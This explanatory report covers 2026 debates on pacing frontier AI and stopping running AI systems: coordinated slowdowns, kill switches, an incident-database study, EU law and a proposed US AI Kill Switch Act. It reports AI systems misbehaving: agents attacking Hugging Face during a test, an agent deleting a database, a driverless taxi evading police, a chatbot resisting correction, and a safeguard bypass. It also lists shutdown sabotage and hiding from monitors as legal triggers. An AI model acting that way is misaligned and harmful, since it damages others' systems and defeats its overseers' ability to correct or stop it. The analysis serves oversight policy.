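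Amodei offers a third explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a "Race to the Top" in which careful companies attract better staff and push others to copy them. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. In the game, this is a reward for halting. Adding 2 to a firm's payoff for halting would have the same effect as subtracting 2 from its payoff for continuing.

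In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi likes the recruiting effect but thinks that by racing ahead, Anthropic also encourages others to build dangerous systems faster. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

The record of 2026 probably makes companies look more willing to halt than they are, because they had reason to announce their pauses but little reason to disclose that they had carried on after a similar scare. Still, the November delay is evidence against the strict version of the argument, in which a company halts only after something goes wrong. Anthropic made that delay voluntarily, nine months after weakening its promise to halt, which is a reason not to put too much weight on the wording of its policy.

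### Proposals to slow down together

In July, days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Perez, the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. They wanted governments to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development.

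The letter asked for the ability to slow down later rather than an immediate halt. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as influencing when developers build AI systems above a given level of capability. The researcher Daniel Eth, quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car.

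In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build better AI. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk.

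His plan has three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second step may need government help, because competition law can restrict agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

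The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators too. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor xAI's Elon Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test.

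Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The other companies also paused without an agreement, which partly supports his view. But each company chose whether to pause and for how long.

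Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly think they can't safely slow down alone. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, said that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that he said later that month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes." On this view, the United States and China are competing, and China wins if the United States halts alone. The Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry and preserve American dominance.

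Amodei shares some of Trump's concern. He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports limits on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against model theft. If these measures work, American companies can slow down without losing their lead. Zvi thinks that lead is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

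### Checking whether a rival has slowed down

Worried companies might halt if they could see that their rivals had halted too. OpenAI complained in November that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs had similar standards.

Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to solving this. He compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator with an employee's access could see whether a training run had stopped. Zvi reports that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, because they want to protect trade secrets. Without that access, evaluators may not be able to confirm that all the computers are idle.

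OpenAI proposed measuring progress by perplexity, a score that is lower the better a model predicts text. The company published its own scores over time and proposed common limits tied to this and other tests. If a model crossed a limit, its developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before development continued. Rivals could then compare their progress without revealing how they trained their models. But a company could keep its best score secret, so an independent party would still have to check.

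Altman had also discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with his staff. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes a later meeting where he went through three proposals the industry had considered. The article predicts that it will be difficult to get every frontier developer to agree.

By November, Amodei wanted the law to require such measures, since he thought nobody should rely entirely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. He also wanted to keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause. Both he and Zvi think liability is necessary but insufficient. It is insufficient partly because a company can't pay more than it has. If a botnet did $500 billion of damage and the company responsible could pay only $100 billion, it would bear a fifth of the harm, like the billing company in the stopping example.

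Slower development would give people time to build better controls, but Perez points out that it would not settle how to stop a system that is already running.

### Whether a kill switch speeds adoption

Security companies present the kill switch as a way to compete more safely. George Kurtz, the head of CrowdStrike, called security "simultaneously the accelerant and the safety net" for new technology in the company's press release. He also compared its kill switch to an airbag. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga told Cybernews that brakes let people go faster, but that having a brake doesn't mean knowing when to press it.

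JetStream Security makes a similar claim in Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*. Its chief executive, Raj Rajamani, says only 17% of organizations run AI at production scale, and blames a lack of trust and control. Fear of losing control may well be one reason, but the 17% figure doesn't show that it is the main one. McKinsey's survey found that operating costs also hold some organizations back, and a kill switch wouldn't reduce those costs.

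If kill switches do speed adoption, they could also encourage riskier use. Gerald Wilde, in *Target Risk* (1994), describes a study of Munich taxis in which drivers with anti-lock brakes braked harder and cornered more sharply than drivers without them, and had about as many accidents. Safety equipment doesn't always have this effect. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belts saved lives, and found no significant evidence that people who wore them drove more dangerously.

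The danger is greater when the safety device prevents only a little of the harm. In the example of the shop with wrong prices, an instant kill switch reduced the number of errors only from 165 to 155. If the owner felt safe enough to run 7% more agents with the same fault rate, there would be slightly more errors than the original 165. The extra agents might still be worth having if the owner paid for all the errors, but customers would bear some of the cost.

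JetStream's product might also reduce harm by making people willing to stop an agent sooner. The company says the product can stop a single agent while the rest keep running, and that an administrator can reverse the stop. If that works, stopping an agent over an alarm that may be false would disrupt much less work. A business that used the product this way would be safer than before if it didn't also give its agents more permissions or watch them less, but it might not be safer if it bought the product to justify removing approval steps.

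## Who may order a stop, and how often AI systems are stopped

In 2026, AI companies mostly decided for themselves when to pause. The main exception came in June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its models. If a company keeps a dangerous agent running, someone outside the company may need the authority to stop it, and few laws establish who has it. Records of past incidents suggest that many harmful AI systems keep running until the harm is done.

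### Four questions about a stop

Perez argues that a kill switch is only one part of a working stop, because people also have to know who may use it and when. *The Law of Stop* therefore asks four questions about any dangerous system:

- What can people halt, how quickly, and with what side effects?
- Who has the authority to halt it, and over whose objection?
- What evidence is enough to justify a halt?
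- Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence?

In an emergency, anyone may press the button that stops an escalator at once. The sight of a trapped rider is enough evidence, and judging it takes no training. Stopping a chemical plant is harder because an abrupt halt can itself release toxic gas. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order, and technical standards specify in advance the conditions that require a shutdown.

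Industrial plants also show how to divide authority between the person who sees a hazard and the person in charge. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown. The qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order one.

### An agent shared by three companies

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to sort applications for nursing jobs and email the people it rejects. A company develops the model and runs it on its own servers. The hospital is the operator, or "deployer" in legal writing, and runs the agent's program on servers rented from a cloud company. Then the agent starts rejecting every nurse who trained abroad.

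The hospital can end the program or withdraw the agent's access to email, the developer can refuse the hospital's requests, and the cloud company can shut down the rented server. None of the three can recall the rejections the agent has already sent.

The hospital has clear authority over its own agent. But if the model is at fault, agents at forty other hospitals may be making the same mistake, and the first hospital has no authority over those. The developer could cut off all forty hospitals' access to the model, but this would also halt any other work they do with it. Whether the cloud company may intervene depends on its contracts.

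The evidence is also scattered. The cloud company sees network traffic and processor load, which look normal. The developer's servers receive the applications as text, but nobody there has a reason to compare them with the hospital's hiring rules. The hospital could find the pattern by checking a day's rejections. A rejected nurse knows immediately that she met every requirement, but a single wrong rejection could be an ordinary mistake.

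Her knowledge also carries little legal weight. The European Union's AI Act gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the system's part in the decision. They can also complain to a public authority, which must consider the complaint but need not act on it. Perez finds that under almost every AI law, the knowledge that counts comes from the companies the law regulates.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real arrangement of this kind. HubSpot, which sells business software, lets its customers set up agents that run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee every way its customers will use these agents, and the customers can't inspect how the model behaves.

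### What stopped harmful systems in practice

To find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop a set of coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently applied the rules to the other 1,400. AI was incidental to the harm in 187 of these, which left 1,213 to analyse.

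In 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80%), nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops came about in five ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private organization's decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 | 14% |
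| A technical cut-off built into the system | 32 | 13% |

Most stops depended on an institution's decision. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it began producing racist messages. In 2022, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Built-in cut-offs, which are closest to the popular idea of a kill switch, were the least common kind of stop.

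Withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop. In 2016, a security robot at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez classes the incident as having no stop. So the 972 cases without a stop include some in which people responded fairly quickly, but only after the victim had been harmed. An agent that deletes a database with one command, as Replit's did, would also be classed as having no stop, however quickly its owner reacted.

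The rule is hard to apply consistently. Uber suspended its driverless car tests in 2018 after one of the cars killed a pedestrian. Perez counts this as a stop, although the pedestrian's death, like the child's injury, had already happened.

### Stops that were available but unused

The study also found that a stop was possible, at least in principle, in every incident. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop (35%), a stop was available and nobody used it. The other 632 lacked either the legal authority for a stop (506 incidents) or the technology (126), according to Perez.

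Stopping an AI system takes both authority and technology, and either can be missing. American courts used scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, in bail and sentencing decisions for years after researchers had documented their inaccuracy and racial skew. The program would have been easy to switch off, but no institution had the job of reviewing or withdrawing it. In a fatal 2016 crash, a Tesla's Autopilot did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and nothing then available could have detected the danger and stopped the car in time.

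The pattern varies with how autonomous the system was. The table below combines Perez's published figures. Subtracting them gives the number of unused stops at each level of autonomy.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that don't act by themselves | 883 | 155 (18%) | 190 | 467 | 71 |
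| Systems that assist a human decision | 210 | 48 (23%) | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Systems that act over several steps with little supervision | 120 | 38 (32%) | 47 | 5 | 30 |

Stops were more common among more autonomous systems. After adjusting for the type of harm, Perez estimates that the odds of a stop were about three times as high for the most autonomous group as for simple tools. The data don't show whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous.

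Perez also concludes that when an autonomous system lacked a stop, the missing element was usually technical, as it was in 30 of 35 cases. In another 47 cases, a stop existed but nobody used it. If these figures are right, noticing problems faster and making it clearer who could order a stop might have helped in more cases than a better switch.

This is only indirect evidence about runaway software agents, because the autonomous group includes driverless cars and patrolling robots, and 81 of its 120 incidents involved physical harm. Only six of the 30 systems that lacked the technology to be stopped were software agents. The study found two cases of a system resisting a stop. In 2022, a Cruise driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting an unrelated political topic into its answers despite its operators' first attempts to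 correct it. The data end before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

### How reliable the incident figures are

The two models often disagreed. They gave the same answer about what stopped the system in 80% of the retained incidents, and about whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because two coders who both answer "no stop" most of the time will often match. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

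κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system, which statisticians usually call moderate agreement, and 0.32 for feasibility, which they usually call fair. The models agreed 80% of the time on what stopped the system, so a kappa of 0.46 implies that they would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance.

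The 80% no-stop rate holds up well despite this. Among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically, the rate was 82.6%. Perez settled the remaining doubtful cases in favour of a stop, and settling them the other way would raise the rate to about 86%. But two models can make the same mistake, and when Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, he had to correct 5.

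The finding that legal authority was usually missing is less secure. One coding rule automatically counted harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Leaving those cases out lowers the legal share of the gaps from 80% to 67%, and counting them as technical gaps lowers it to 41%. Perez ran a milder test, reversing only the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement, and got a legal share of 68% at the lowest. It was also hard to tell an unused stop from a missing one, and the models disagreed about this in 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop.

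Successful stops that nobody reported are a larger source of uncertainty. The database accepts near misses, but nobody knows how many go unreported. If 2,000 stops had gone unreported, the true share of incidents without a stop would be about 30%. So the study shows that most publicly known AI harms were not stopped, but it doesn't show how often people fail to stop AI systems in general.

### What agent makers disclose about stopping

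Staufer and colleagues examined what companies had made public about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. For 20 of them, the documentation described a way to pause or stop the agent. Four others, Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, can act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, a company can stop one misbehaving agent only by stopping every agent or withdrawing the whole deployment.

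In the same index, 20 agents have a documented stop feature. Perez cites the index as finding that most developers disclose almost nothing about oversight or stop features, which is too strong for stop features. The researchers read documentation and did not test the agents, so some documented stop features might not work, and some agents might have working ones that are not documented. Only four companies gave substantive comments on their own products' entries.

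Outsiders have less information about an agent than its users do. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents publish stable identifiers and network addresses that let a website verify their traffic, while 6 identify themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent attached a cryptographic signature to each request. The owner of a website under attack may therefore not know whom to tell, as Hugging Face found in July.

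### What European law requires

Two articles of the EU's AI Act deal directly with stopping a running system. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market, to design the system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend use of the system, and to inform the provider or distributor and the public authority, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

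Companies don't have to comply with either article yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the hospital would have to suspend its agent once it had reason to suspect unlawful discrimination. The hospital might also have to supply the stop button, because a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties, even if another company still runs the model. Perez points out that this can shift the duty to act to a company less able to stop the system. Neither article would cover the agent that ordered too many candles for a shop, because managing stock for a small shop is not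 a high-risk use.

No public authority may stop an AI system directly. If a national authority finds that a system presents a risk, it can require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it, and can allow up to 15 working days for this. By comparison, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about 58 hours. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

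Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies, and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only the laws of the EU, South Korea and Vietnam provide a way to stop a system in operation. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the law doesn't specify which agency should act.

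### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When the US government wanted to restrict an AI model in June 2026, it had no law made for the purpose. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic offered it only to selected cybersecurity teams and infrastructure companies. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone.

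Anthropic could halt the models quickly because it controlled access to them. The other three of Perez's questions were in dispute. The order is unpublished, and the government has not stated its legal basis. The government cited a demonstrated way around Fable's safeguards as evidence, but it disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do comparable things, and that nobody had shown any harm. No independent body had the job of deciding which side's technical judgment was right. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

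Restoring access took much longer than removing it. Perez recounts that Anthropic trained a classifier, a filter that detects dangerous requests, to block the demonstrated method. Access then returned in stages, ending on 1 July, 19 days after the order, when Fable 5 became available worldwide again.

Legitimate users, including the security teams that had been using Mythos 5 for defence, lost access to the models for up to 19 days. They got a safer product in return if the government was right about the danger, but if Anthropic was right, they lost access to prevent something that people could already do with other models.

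### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. According to Perez, the bill had gone to a subcommittee and had not become law by early October. The details here come from the sponsor's text dated 13 July.

The bill would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. Companies would have to comply if they made such a system available to others and, with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. Someone running OpenClaw at home would be exempt, but the company supplying the model might not be.

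These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use these powers after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any one of four events would qualify:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
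- unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- the system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

A company that received an order would have to confirm that it had carried it out and preserve the model's parameters and activity records, which investigators would need. A company that violated an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

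Under the bill, the power to order a stop begins only after an incident, but some supporters describe a broader power. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), a press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says the government could act when a system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk only in a passage that requires the Secretary to consider whether companies must have graduated measures ready, such as slowing a system down.

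The press release cites the Hugging Face attack and the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as reasons for the bill, but the bill might not have authorized a stop in either case. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the controlled environment, and a court might agree. The Fable 5 case involved a way for users to get around safeguards, which isn't one of the four events.

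In other respects, the bill is too broad. Its loss-of-control category has no minimum amount of harm, so read literally, it could cover an agent that books a restaurant table its user didn't ask for, like the student's AutoGPT. The government's response would have to be proportionate, which should rule out shutting down a major model over such a booking. But the category leaves officials a lot of room to decide what counts as an incident.

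State laws don't fill the gap. In 2024, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and every derivative under their control, but the governor vetoed it. California now requires developers to report serious safety incidents, and New York will from January 2027. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, but neither law authorizes anyone to stop the model.

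### Wrongful stops and missed ones

Making a stop easier to use prevents some harm but also makes mistakes and abuse more likely. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. After a rider's clothing got caught in an escalator and strangled the rider, the authority ordered prominent signs about the buttons.

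Nobody has a good count of both missed stops and false alarms for AI systems. The AI Incident Database collects harms involving AI, so it includes many missed stops but would usually omit a company that shut down a harmless agent and lost a week's work. The study's 80% therefore isn't enough to conclude that people should stop AI systems more often overall, which depends on how many false alarms they would act on and how much harm each unnecessary stop would do.

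The cost of a wrongful stop depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose withdrawing a model costs its users and developer $10 million a day, and officials fear a misuse that would do $1 billion of damage. The stopping rule from the billing example then gives these thresholds:

| Length of the stop | Cost | Worthwhile if the chance of real danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $10 million | 1% |
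| 7 days | $70 million | 7% |
| 19 days | $190 million | 19% |

This favours letting officials order a short stop on weak evidence and requiring stronger evidence to extend it. But the short stop must be long enough for them to learn something. If they know no more after a day and renew the order eighteen times, the total cost is the same $190 million.

Perez proposes emergency orders that would give reasons, expire after a short period unless officials showed again that they were necessary, and set out the conditions for resuming service. Companies would also get a prompt review. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for a review but sets no expiry date for orders. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary did not answer, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force throughout this process.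 The company could then go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

Waiting for proof is risky, especially when the harm is irreversible. Under the bill's test for unintended behaviour, officials could have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million in damage unless another category applied. Aviation regulators can act sooner. In 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence after flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes.

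The hospital could divide authority much as California's refineries do. Any recruiter who noticed a strange pattern could pause the agent's emails, while a named manager would decide whether to shut the agent down. A mistaken pause would delay some emails by a few hours, so the hospital could allow pauses on little evidence.

An agent that assigns patients to emergency care is much harder to stop, because a wrongful stop could kill someone. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI, enough to assess patients, authorize payments or supply water. The extra staff and equipment would be expensive and rarely needed, but a mistaken stop would do less harm, and officials would have less reason to hesitate over a necessary one.
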